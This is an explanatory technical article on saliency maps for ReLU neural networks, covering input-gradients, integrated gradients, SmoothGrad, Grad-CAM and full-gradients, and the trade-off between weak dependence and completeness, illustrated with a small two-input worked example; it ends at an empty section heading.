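# Saliency maps as approximations of a neural network's function, and what they can and cannot show

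## What a saliency map is and what a network computes

A saliency map scores how important each input feature is to one particular output of a neural network, for one particular input. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is usually the score of a class such as "dog", so the importance scores can be arranged in the shape of the image and shown as a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colours, with red for features that increase the output and blue for features that decrease it. Many maps show only the size of each score, not its sign. Saliency maps are also called "sensitivity maps" or "attribution maps", though these names sometimes refer to different methods.

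### Layers, weights and biases

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called its bias. In the networks most relevant here, the neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, the network function f maps an input x, a list of D numbers, to one chosen output number.

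Here is a network function small enough to work out by hand:

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1) + 3·relu(x2) + 2·relu(x1 − x2 − 1)

The network takes two inputs and has three neurons. The neurons have biases 0, 0 and −1, and the output layer multiplies their outputs by 1, 3 and 2. When both inputs are positive, the first two neurons pass them along unchanged, and only the third can switch on or off. When x1 − x2 is 1 or less, the third neuron outputs zero and f equals x1 + 3·x2. When x1 − x2 exceeds 1, f equals x1 + 3·x2 + 2·(x1 − x2 − 1), which simplifies to 3·x1 + x2 − 2.

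At the input (2, 0.9) the difference is 1.1, so the second formula applies and f(2, 0.9) = 6 + 0.9 − 2 = 4.9. At (4, 1.8) the same formula gives 12 + 1.8 − 2 = 11.8. Doubling both inputs more than doubles the output because the −2 stays the same.

Every ReLU network breaks up into formulas in this way. Fix which neurons are on and which are off. An off neuron gives zero, an on neuron gives a weighted sum plus a constant, and weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write this out by replacing each layer's ReLU with a matrix D that has a 1 on its diagonal for every neuron that is on and zeros elsewhere. With weight matrices A1, A2, A3 and bias vectors b1, b2, b3, a network with two hidden layers becomes

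f(x) = A3·D2·(A2·D1·(A1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

Multiplying this out gives w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. The weights w are A3·D2·A2·D1·A1. The constant b is A3·D2·A2·D1·b1 + A3·D2·b2 + b3, which includes the biases from every layer.

A linear region is a set of inputs on which one such formula holds. For positive inputs, the small network has two regions, one with w = (1, 3) and b = 0 and the other with w = (3, 1) and b = −2. The regions meet along the line x1 − x2 = 1, where both formulas give 4·x2 + 1, so the function is continuous there but its gradient changes. If negative inputs are also allowed, the network has seven regions.

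Authors disagree on what counts as a region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use that are not equivalent. They also show a network of six hidden neurons that has seven on-off patterns but only three distinct formulas. The formula, rather than the on-off pattern, is what matters for reading a saliency map.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Typical networks seem to have far fewer regions than this maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) found that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space of an untrained network grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. It also found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is roughly one over the number of neurons, so an input to a large network is typically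 close to a region where a different linear formula applies.

### Derivatives

The derivative of f with respect to x1 is the change in the output per unit change in x1, for a very small change with x2 held fixed. At the input (2, 0.9), raising x1 from 2 to 2.01 raises the output from 4.9 to 4.93, so the derivative is 3. Raising x2 by 0.01 instead gives 4.91, so the derivative with respect to x2 is 1. These two derivatives are the entries of w, as they are everywhere inside a linear region.

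The derivative can mispredict the output when the change in input is not very small. If x1 falls from 2 to 1.5, the derivative predicts that the output will drop by 1.5, to 3.4. The true output is 4.2, because the input has crossed into the neighbouring region, where x1 has less effect on the output.

Backpropagation, the same procedure used in training, computes all D derivatives in one backward pass through the network. Gradient-based maps therefore take very little computation, which is a large part of why they became popular.

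### The standard maps

The simplest saliency map is the input-gradient, the list of derivatives itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where a large weight marks an important pixel. They approximated a deep network's class score near one image as w·I + b, where I is the image, and drew the absolute values of w, ignoring the constant b. For colour images, where w has three values per pixel, they kept only the largest absolute value. They interpreted the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. The small network's input-gradient at (2, 0.9) is (3, 1).

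Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, giving x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at x stays constant all the way to zero. The method therefore implicitly compares each input with zero. If black pixels have the value 0, a black ball on a white background gets a score of zero, however much the classifier depends on it. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that when researchers first rescale their data to have mean zero, the comparison is with the average state.

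Integrated gradients bring the comparison into the open. The user chooses a baseline x′, often a black image, and the score of feature i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Integrated gradients scores a feature by averaging the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplying by how far the feature has moved. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) motivates this with the one-input function 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the derivative alone gives the input no credit for the rise. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to f(x) −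 f(x′), where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The integral has to be approximated, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that derivatives jump about between images no human could tell apart. Their remedy is to make n copies of the input, add random Gaussian noise to each, compute a map for every copy and take the average:

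M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

In the small network, moving x1 from 2 to 1.8 changes the gradient from (3, 1) to (1, 3), which reverses the ranking of the inputs. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each input, about 76% of the noisy copies of (2, 0.9) stay on the original point's side of the crease, and the gradient averaged over all the copies is about (2.52, 1.48). This average changes less when the input moves slightly, but it is not the gradient at the input or in any other region. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with.

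Grad-CAM works further inside the network. It needs a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of responses that keeps the layout of the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) usually uses the last convolutional layer. It computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of each feature map A_k, averages those derivatives into one weight α_k, and forms relu(Σ α_k·A_k). The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. For VGG and AlexNet, two well-known image networks of the time, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph, so a smooth blob over a dog's head may come from only a handful of numbers.

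### What people use them for

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps could locate objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, they reached an error of 46.4% with a network trained without object outlines, while the winner, which was trained on the task, had an error of 29.9%. Saliency maps are now more commonly used to check what a classifier relies on. A classifier of medical scans, for example, can score well by relying on scanner artefacts or the patient's border. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* lists Grad-CAM among the most widely used explanation techniques in that field, but warns that saliency methods do not always highlight the diagnostically relevant region. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly considers attribution methods good for triage, debugging and a first audit, but insufficient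 alone to explain a network's internal computation.

One example from climate research is CTEFNet, a network that predicts the Niño 3.4 index up to 24 months ahead. The index is a standard measure of El Niño based on sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific. The network's input is a year of monthly maps of nine ocean and atmosphere variables, roughly 2.3 million numbers. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed input-gradients of the predicted index and averaged them over 11 El Niño events. From about nine months ahead, the predicted index rises with warmth in the eastern tropical Pacific and falls with warmth in the North Tropical Atlantic. Both relationships fit established accounts of how El Niño develops. The team also changed the inputs by realistic amounts and found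 that the forecasts changed by about as much as the gradients predicted.

In an experiment on simulated convection, where the governing equations supply the correct derivatives, Chen and colleagues trained four networks that all forecast well. For three of them, the error in the gradients was larger than the correct gradient itself in nearly every test run. One of these three was the second-best forecaster, yet the cosine similarity between its gradients and the correct ones averaged only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect alignment. Each network's gradients did predict how that network responded to changed inputs. An input-gradient map is therefore evidence about the network function, but it doesn't show whether that function resembles the world.

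### One number short

Even as a description of the network function, a saliency map is incomplete. Inside a linear region, the function is w·x + b. With D inputs, describing it takes D weights and one constant, or D + 1 numbers, but a saliency map has only D. This argument comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*.

In the region around (2, 0.9), the three numbers are 3, 1 and −2, and the input-gradient gives only the first two. Multiplying these by the inputs and adding the results gives 3·2 + 1·0.9 = 6.9, which is 2 more than the true output. The gradient and the input are also not enough to distinguish f from a function equal to 3·x1 + x2 + 50 in the same region, which has the same gradient there.

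The missing number, b, can be large whether it is one of three numbers or one of 2.3 million, because it combines biases from all over the network. It also changes from region to region. In the small example, it is −2 on one side of the crease and 0 on the other. Srinivas and Fleuret grant that leaving out the constant seems harmless in a linear model, but they argue that the effect compounds quickly in a network with a bias at every neuron. They also prove that no saliency map can in general have two properties people commonly want from one, and they present a longer list of numbers, the full-gradients, from which the output can be recovered exactly.

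## Choosing what the map should tell you

How much the missing constant matters depends on what the user wants to learn from the map. They may want to know how the output would change if a feature changed slightly (sensitivity), or how much of the output the feature accounts for (contribution). In a deep network these usually differ, and no saliency map can fully show both.

### Sensitivity and contribution

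Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model of two investments. Each unit invested returns 1.05 in investment 1 and 10 in investment 2. These are the model's derivatives, so the next unit would earn about ten times as much in investment 2. Suppose an investor has put 1,000 into investment 1 and 50 into investment 2. Multiplying each amount by its derivative gives 1,050 and 500, so most of the total return comes from investment 1, despite its smaller derivative.

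Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives a local attribution and the products a global attribution, though both explain a single input. The names can be misleading because other authors use "global" for explanations of a network's behaviour across a whole dataset. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts Ancona and colleagues' distinction and advises comparing the two kinds separately.

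A map that shows how sensitive a model is to each feature can be useless for showing how far each feature moved a particular prediction. In a regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), both the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently gave a score of about one to each of three features with linear effects. Those scores are the correct slopes, but how far a feature moved a prediction also depends on the feature's value. The paper concludes that both methods are unsuitable for explaining individual effects.

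The climate researchers who studied CTEFNet wanted sensitivities, meaning how the predicted El Niño index would respond to a warmer patch of ocean. An insurer explaining a premium wants contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give this as a case where the scores should add up to the prediction, because people use the predicted number and not just the top label. They also studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Their scores summed to the prediction, so they could compute each type's share of it, which they could not have done from derivatives alone. Pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs for −3%.

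### Weak dependence and completeness

Srinivas and Fleuret turn each idea into a minimal formal requirement. For sensitivity, they start from a function that equals w_i·x + b_i on each region U_i. Each region is open (it excludes its boundary) and connected (it is in one piece). A saliency map S has weak dependence if, within each U_i, it depends only on w_i and b_i, not on x. The input-gradient has this property. In the small network from the previous section, it is (3, 1) at both (2, 0.9) and (4, 1.8), which lie in the same region.

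For contribution, they require completeness. A map is complete if there is a fixed rule φ such that

φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every function f and every input x

The rule receives the map and the input but knows nothing else about the network. A second version allows a baseline x0, whose own map is S0(x0):

φ(S(x), S0(x0), x, x0) = f(x) − f(x0)

Most other authors, including Sundararajan and colleagues, use "completeness" to mean the stricter additive completeness, where φ adds up the scores. For example, the function x1 + 3·x2 has gradient (1, 3) everywhere, so its scores sum to 4 whatever the output is. Multiplying each score by its input and then adding gives the output exactly, so for this function the gradient is complete in the looser sense but not additively complete.

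Additive completeness conflicts with weak dependence. Weak dependence keeps the scores the same throughout a region, so their sum stays the same too, but the output changes from point to point unless the function is flat there. At (2, 0.9) the scores would have to sum to 4.9, and at (4, 1.8) the same scores would have to sum to 11.8. A fixed baseline doesn't help, since it subtracts the same number from both. The looser definition of completeness avoids this problem because φ can use x as well as the scores, but Srinivas and Fleuret's Proposition 1 states that even then no saliency map can in general have both weak dependence and completeness.

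### The proof

The proof covers all piecewise-linear functions that share one set of regions. On any one region U, each function has the form w·x + b.

1. By weak dependence, the map on U depends only on w and b. It therefore turns D + 1 numbers into D scores.
2. Such a conversion is many-to-one. Some pair of functions f and f′ must have different parameters on U, (w, b) and (w′, b′), but the same map S.
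3. By completeness, φ(S, x) must equal w·x + b for the function f. It must also equal w′·x + b′ for f′, since φ receives the same map and the same input in both cases.
4. The two formulas must therefore agree at every x in U. Because U is open, x can move slightly in any direction, and the formulas can keep agreeing only if w = w′. Then b = b′ as well, which contradicts step 2.

For the input-gradient, it is easy to find a pair of networks like those in step 2. Take the small network and change the bias of its third neuron from −1 to −0.5:

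f′(x1, x2) = relu(x1) + 3·relu(x2) + 2·relu(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

At (2, 0.9) the third neuron is on in both networks. The original formula there is 3·x1 + x2 − 2 and the new one is 3·x1 + x2 − 1, so the output rises from 4.9 to 5.9. The gradient stays at (3, 1) and Input×Gradient stays at (6, 0.9), so neither map shows that the output has grown by a fifth.

Step 2 of the proof needs more than a count of numbers, because an unusual encoding can fit D + 1 numbers into D without loss. Suppose D = 1, w = 0.314 and b = 0.271. Taking digits from w and b in turn gives the single score 0.321741. A rule can recover both numbers from this score and compute w·x + b. With some care over signs and decimal points, this works for any w and b. Such a map would be constant within each region and complete, so the proposition is false as Srinivas and Fleuret state it.

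The argument holds if the scores change continuously with w and b. Step 2 then follows from topology, because no continuous function from a space of D + 1 dimensions to one of D dimensions is one-to-one. The digit coding is not continuous. With w fixed at 0.314, raising b from 0.2999 to 0.3000 moves the score from 0.32194909 to 0.33104, about 90 times as far as b moved. Continuity is a mild requirement for an importance score, because readers take a larger score to mean a more important feature, and the size of a digit-coded score has no such meaning.

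### Adding a baseline

A baseline makes the task easier, because the map has to account only for a difference. Suppose the input x lies in region i and the baseline x0 in region j. Srinivas and Fleuret now take two functions whose maps agree in both regions. Completeness would require

w_i·x + b_i − w_j·x0 − b_j = w′_i·x + b′_i − w′_j·x0 − b′_j

for all x in region i and all x0 in region j. Moving x alone shows that w_i = w′_i, and moving x0 alone shows that w_j = w′_j. What remains is b_i − b_j = b′_i − b′_j. The constants themselves can differ between the two functions, but the gap between them must be the same, and in general it isn't.

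This part of the proof lets the constants in different regions vary independently, but in a ReLU network they can't, because the function has to be continuous where regions meet. If the gradient is (1, 3) on one side of the line x1 − x2 = 1 and (3, 1) on the other, the constant must drop by 2 from the first side to the second. A rule that was given the line's location could calculate this drop from the gradients. φ is not given the location, and the pair of networks above shows why that matters. At the baseline (0.5, 0.5), both networks output 2 and have the gradient (1, 3), and their gradients at (2, 0.9) also match. But the output changes by 2.9 between these points in one network and by 3.9 in the other, because their creases are in different places.

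Srinivas and Fleuret name two exceptions. The first is a ReLU network without biases, where every b is zero and w·x gives the whole output. The second is an input and a baseline in the same linear region, where the constant cancels and f(x) − f(x0) = w·(x − x0). From (2, 0.9) to (4, 1.8), for instance, the gradient gives a rise of 3·2 + 1·0.9 = 6.9, which is exactly the rise from 4.9 to 11.8. The second exception rarely applies when comparing a photograph with a black image, because a large network usually has a region boundary close to any given input.

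Outside these exceptions, the user of a saliency map has to either give up one property or keep more than D numbers, as full-gradients do.

### What completeness costs

Integrated gradients does not satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the consequences with a function of two inputs that equals x1 + 3·x2 when neither input exceeds 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. They use (0, 0) as the baseline.

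For the input (1.5, 1.5), the first two thirds of the path from the baseline fall under the formula x1 + 3·x2 and the last third falls under 3·x1 + x2. The average derivatives are 5/3 and 7/3, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives scores of (2.5, 3.5). At (2, 2), the features tie with scores of (4, 4). For (4, 4), only the first quarter of the path falls under x1 + 3·x2, and the ranking reverses, with scores of (10, 6). But all three inputs fall under 3·x1 + x2, where the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2.

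This example has two weaknesses. First, the function is discontinuous, so no ReLU network can compute it exactly. Its value is 0 at (1.5, 1) and about 5.5 when x2 is slightly larger. Second, its formulas contain no constants, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives the full output everywhere. The input-gradient is also weakly dependent, so for this function a user can have both weak dependence and a recoverable output.

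The small ReLU network has neither problem, and the same reversal happens there. With the baseline at (0, 0), the path to (2, 0.9) crosses the crease after about 91% of its length. The gradient is (1, 3) before the crease and (3, 1) after it, so the average is about (1.18, 2.82). Multiplying by the inputs gives scores of (2.36, 2.54). The path to (4, 1.8) crosses the crease after about 45% of its length, so the average gradient is about (2.09, 1.91) and the scores are (8.36, 3.44).

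| | At (2, 0.9) | At (4, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| Input-gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Input×Gradient | (6, 0.9), sum 6.9 | (12, 1.8), sum 13.8 |
| Integrated gradients | (2.36, 2.54), sum 4.9 | (8.36, 3.44), sum 11.8 |

Someone who used integrated gradients at (2, 0.9) to decide which feature to nudge would pick x2, and would get a third of the effect of nudging x1.

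### In defence of integrated gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret call such scores counter-intuitive, which assumes that the map should measure sensitivity. Integrated gradients instead accounts for the change in output between the baseline and the input. x2 had the larger derivative for 91% of the path to (2, 0.9), so its higher score is reasonable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, argue that completeness gives the scores a unit. A score of 2.54 means that the feature contributed 2.54 to the change in output, and a negative score would mean that the feature lowered it. The scores also reflect the change in bias that did not affect the gradient. When the third neuron's bias goes from −1 to −0.5, the scores at (2, 0.9) move from (2.36, 2.54) to (4.18, 1.72), and their sum rises to 5.9.

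Saturation gives a stronger reason to prefer it. A function saturates when it levels off, as 1 − relu(1 − x) did in the previous section, and the derivative for a feature that has already had a large effect is then small or zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a more gradual example, 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1, where its derivative is only about 0.034. With the baseline at 0, integrated gradients assigns the input the full 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues formally require that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must have a nonzero score. Any additively complete method meets this requirement, because only the changed feature could account for the difference.

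Srinivas and Fleuret address saturation another way, by giving credit to the network's biases. They write 1 − relu(1 − x) as a − relu(b − x), with a = b = 1. At x = 2, the full-gradients assign 1 to the bias a and 0 to the bias b. These attributions exactly describe the formula that applies at x = 2 and need no baseline, but they don't show that raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output.

Integrated gradients can also be steadier than the gradient near a crease. At (2, 1), which is on the crease of the small network, its scores are (2, 3), and they move gradually to (2.36, 2.54) as x2 falls to 0.9. The gradient jumps from (1, 3) to (3, 1) when the input crosses the crease. Integrated gradients are not always continuous in the input, although Sarpong and Commey list them as such. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that for max(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the whole path runs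 along a crease, where the derivatives don't exist. Near that input, all the credit goes to x1 if x1 is slightly larger and to x2 if x2 is slightly larger.

The main difficulty with integrated gradients is the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the function x1·x2 at (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the scores are (1/2, 1/2). From (1, 0), where only x2 has to change, they are (0, 1). Both results are correct, but for different comparisons. In the small network, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.3) changes the scores at (2, 0.9) from (2.36, 2.54) to (1.5, 0.6), so x1 again scores higher than x2. This baseline lies in the same region as the input, so each score is the gradient multiplied by the feature's change from the baseline.

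Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores sum to approximately the network's output. They add that the baseline should contain no signal. An adversarial image, altered imperceptibly to fool the network, might have a near-zero score for "elephant", but the alteration would leave traces in the map. They also recommend checking that the scores add up, because software replaces the integral with a finite number of steps. At (2, 0.9), where the true output is 4.9, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives scores that sum to 6.9 with one step (which is the same as Input×Gradient), 5.14 with five and 4.92 with ten.

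Even with a fixed baseline, completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the features. Integrated gradients comes from economics, where the same formula divides a project's cost among participants according to their demands. Another cost-sharing method, the Shapley value, switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every order. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

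They had nonetheless argued that a short list of axioms leads to integrated gradients alone. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, later papers found counterexamples to this argument. Their replacement starts with four conditions. The scores must satisfy completeness and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores), features that never affect the output must score zero, and no score can be negative when the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. For smooth enough functions, these conditions allow any average over paths along which no feature reverses direction. The Shapley value is one such average. To single out integrated gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add further conditions. In one version, they consider only methods that use a single path, and require that interchangeable features be treated equally and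 that scores not depend on the units of measurement. These results are useful for choosing among contribution methods, but not to someone who wants sensitivities.

### How much the axioms determine

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, are more critical of a similar set of axioms. They show that additive completeness relative to a baseline x′, linearity, and sensitivity together force every method towards the same formula. Sensitivity here means only that a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.

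Start with a function that depends on a single feature j. Every other feature scores zero, so by completeness feature j must receive the whole difference in output. For the function x_j itself, that is x_j − x′_j. A linear function is a weighted sum of such functions, so by linearity each feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Now take any function with continuous second derivatives and split it into its linear approximation at x and a remainder R. By linearity again,

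score of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i + (score of feature i for R)

When the baseline is zero, the first term is Input×Gradient. Methods that satisfy the axioms differ only in how they treat R.

To limit that disagreement, Taimeskhanov and Garreau also assume that a small change to the function changes the scores by at most L times as much. For inputs between 0 and 1, the vector of the remainder's scores then has a length of at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features and M is the function's greatest curvature, measured by its second derivatives. For a linear function, M is zero and every method gives the same scores.

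The bound is loose for images, because a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and with that many, even slight curvature leaves a wide margin. More seriously, integrated gradients does not satisfy the added assumption. The function sin(n(x1 − x2))/n, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), is a counterexample. As n grows, the function shrinks towards zero everywhere, but its gradient along the diagonal path is always (1, −1), and so are its scores. The gap between integrated gradients and the linear term can still be bounded directly. The gradient can't change by more than M times the distance travelled, so the gap is at most M·√d/2. For smooth functions, then, the link between low curvature and agreement still holds.

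ReLU networks are harder because their gradients change abruptly at creases. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest treating such a network as the limit of smoothed copies as the smoothing is reduced. But as the smoothing decreases, the curvature at each crease grows without limit, and so does the bound. In the small network at (2, 0.9), the difference between integrated gradients and Input×Gradient is about (−3.64, 1.64), which is large compared with the output of 4.9. The two components of this difference add up to −2, the constant b in that region. Integrated gradients divides this constant between the two features according to the path from the baseline, while Input×Gradient leaves it out.

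Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove two further conflicts between axioms. First, if unused features must score zero, the scores cannot always sum to the output itself, without a baseline. A function that always outputs 5 has no features that affect it, so its scores are all zero and cannot sum to 5. Second, completeness conflicts with requiring a zero score for every feature that has no effect near the input. Their counterexample is a step function, but the saturating function 1 − relu(1 − x) also works. Near x = 2 the input has no effect, so the requirement gives it a score of 0, whereas completeness with a baseline of 0 gives it 1. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the same conflict, but this example shows it without an argument about fitting D + 1 numbers into D.

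Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by dropping completeness and keeping linearity. The user chooses how to score simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then builds scores for more complicated functions from these. One natural choice scores each feature by the network's average output when that feature is held fixed and the others vary over their full ranges. On the unit square, where the small network equals x1 + 3·x2, the scores are x1 + 1.5 and 3·x2 + 0.5, which sum to 2 more than the output. Each score is the expected output given that feature alone, rather than a sensitivity or a share of the output.

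### Which method has which property

Sarpong and Commey compare 27 methods on nine properties, which do not include weak dependence. The table below covers the methods discussed so far, plus guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that only positive signals get through each ReLU. DeepLIFT compares every neuron's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes the differences back to the inputs.

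Input×Gradient generally has neither weak dependence nor completeness. It changes within a region because the input values change, and its sum leaves out b. It is complete for ReLU networks without biases, not only for linear functions as Sarpong and Commey say. The input-gradient is also complete for those networks, although its values don't generally sum to the output. SmoothGrad lacks weak dependence because it averages gradients across region boundaries. With the noise level used earlier, it gives about (2.52, 1.48) at (2, 0.9) and (3, 1) at (4, 1.8). Grad-CAM lacks weak dependence because it multiplies derivatives by activations, which vary with the input.

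Srinivas and Fleuret classify guided backpropagation and full-gradients as weakly dependent because both stay constant as long as no neuron switches on or off. Strictly, both also depend on the network's individual weights and biases, not just on the region's w and b.

| Method | Weak dependence | Completeness | Additive completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient | Yes | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Constant within a region | No | No |
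| SmoothGrad | No | No | No |
| Input×Gradient | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | No | Yes, with a baseline | Yes, with a baseline |
| DeepLIFT | No | Yes, with a baseline | Yes, with a baseline |
| Full-gradients (D + F numbers, not a saliency map) | Constant within a region | Yes | No, the input-gradient must first be multiplied by the input |

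## Computing the full-gradients and checking that they add up

A saliency map cannot represent the constant b, but the full-gradients include it, split into one number for each bias in the network. Backpropagation already passes through every layer to reach the input, so it can produce these numbers with little extra computation.

### The procedure

1. Choose one output number. For a classifier this is usually the score of one class, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, uses scores because the derivatives of a probability shrink when the network is nearly certain.
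2. Run the network on the input x and record the output f(x).
3. Run backpropagation from that output and collect its derivative with respect to every input and every bias.
4. Multiply the derivative for each bias by the value of the bias. These products are the bias-gradients.
5. Multiply the derivative for each input by the value of the input, add up the products, and add all the bias-gradients.
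6. Compare the total with f(x). The difference is the completeness error. In a ReLU network it should be zero, apart from rounding.

Step 6 relies on the equation

f(x) = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

where the first sum runs over the D inputs and the second over the F biases. Idiap's *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps* (2019), the reference code for the method, runs the comparison in step 6 automatically when the user loads a network.

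Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the terminology varies. In their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret use "bias-gradient" to mean the derivative multiplied by the bias, but on their conference poster they use it to mean the derivative alone.

A convolutional filter has a single bias, which the network adds at every position in the image. VGG-16 has 13,416 bias parameters, and for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels its convolutional layers add biases at about 13.5 million places. The total is the same whether the user computes one product per parameter or one per place. Srinivas and Fleuret compute one per place, because the bias-gradients of a filter then form a grid that can be laid over the image.

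### Why the total equals the output

For a ReLU network without biases, the proof takes a few lines. If k is positive, then relu(k·z) = k·relu(z), and weighted sums scale in the same way. Multiplying the input by k therefore multiplies every number in the network by k, including the output:

f(k·x) = k·f(x)

Now let k be 1 + ε, where ε is tiny. The scaling rule gives f(x + ε·x) = f(x) + ε·f(x). The derivatives predict the same output as f(x) + ε·∇f(x)·x, because each input x_i has moved by ε·x_i. The two expressions must agree, so

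f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

The first two neurons of the small network together compute x1 + 3·x2 for positive inputs, so doubling the input (2, 0.9) doubles their output from 4.7 to 9.4. The third neuron doesn't scale this way, because its bias of −1 stays the same when the inputs double.

To extend the proof to networks with biases, Srinivas and Fleuret turn each bias into a weight. They give the network F additional inputs, each fixed at 1, and connect each one to a neuron with a weight equal to that neuron's bias. The neuron receives b_j·1 instead of b_j, so nothing in the computation changes, but the new network has D + F inputs and no biases. The result above then applies:

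f(x) = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ 1 · ∂f/∂u_j

where u_j is the jth additional input. The network uses u_j only in the product b_j·u_j, so changing u_j by a small amount has b_j times the effect of adding that amount directly to the neuron. Changing b_j has exactly the effect of adding the amount directly, because u_j is 1. The derivative ∂f/∂u_j is therefore b_j·∂f/∂b_j, which is the bias-gradient.

The equation also holds on a crease, where the derivatives do not exist and software uses the derivatives from one side. At (2, 1) the third neuron of the small network receives exactly zero. If the software treats the neuron as off, the total is 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. If it treats the neuron as on, the total is 3·2 + 1·1 − 2 = 5. The choice of side changes the full-gradients but not their total, because a neuron that receives zero adds nothing either way.

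### Earlier work on biases as inputs

Researchers had treated biases as inputs before 2019, in work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron divides its score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that in a piecewise-linear network the basic version of LRP reduces to Input×Gradient if the biases also receive a share of the score. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues proved the same in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) for networks with ReLU and max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. They modelled the biases as an input neuron with a constant activation of 1.

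A conference reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper asked them to cite both results. The reviewer thought the new idea was extending the scheme to constants that are not bias parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that others had noticed that including biases restores completeness, but say nobody had built an attribution method on that observation.

*Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) did build an additively complete saliency map with only D scores in the same year, but with a different aim. Its method, bias backpropagation, works backwards through the layers and divides each neuron's bias among the neuron's inputs, until all of b has reached the input features. The resulting shares are added to Input×Gradient. The user has to choose how to divide each bias, and the paper offers three rules. The first assigns most of a negative bias to the inputs that pushed the neuron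 up most. In the small network at (2, 0.9), this rule splits the −2 into about −1.90 for x1 and −0.10 for x2, so the complete scores are (4.10, 0.80). Integrated gradients splits the same −2 into −3.64 and +1.64. Full-gradients don't require this choice, because the −2 stays with the neuron it comes from.

### The running example

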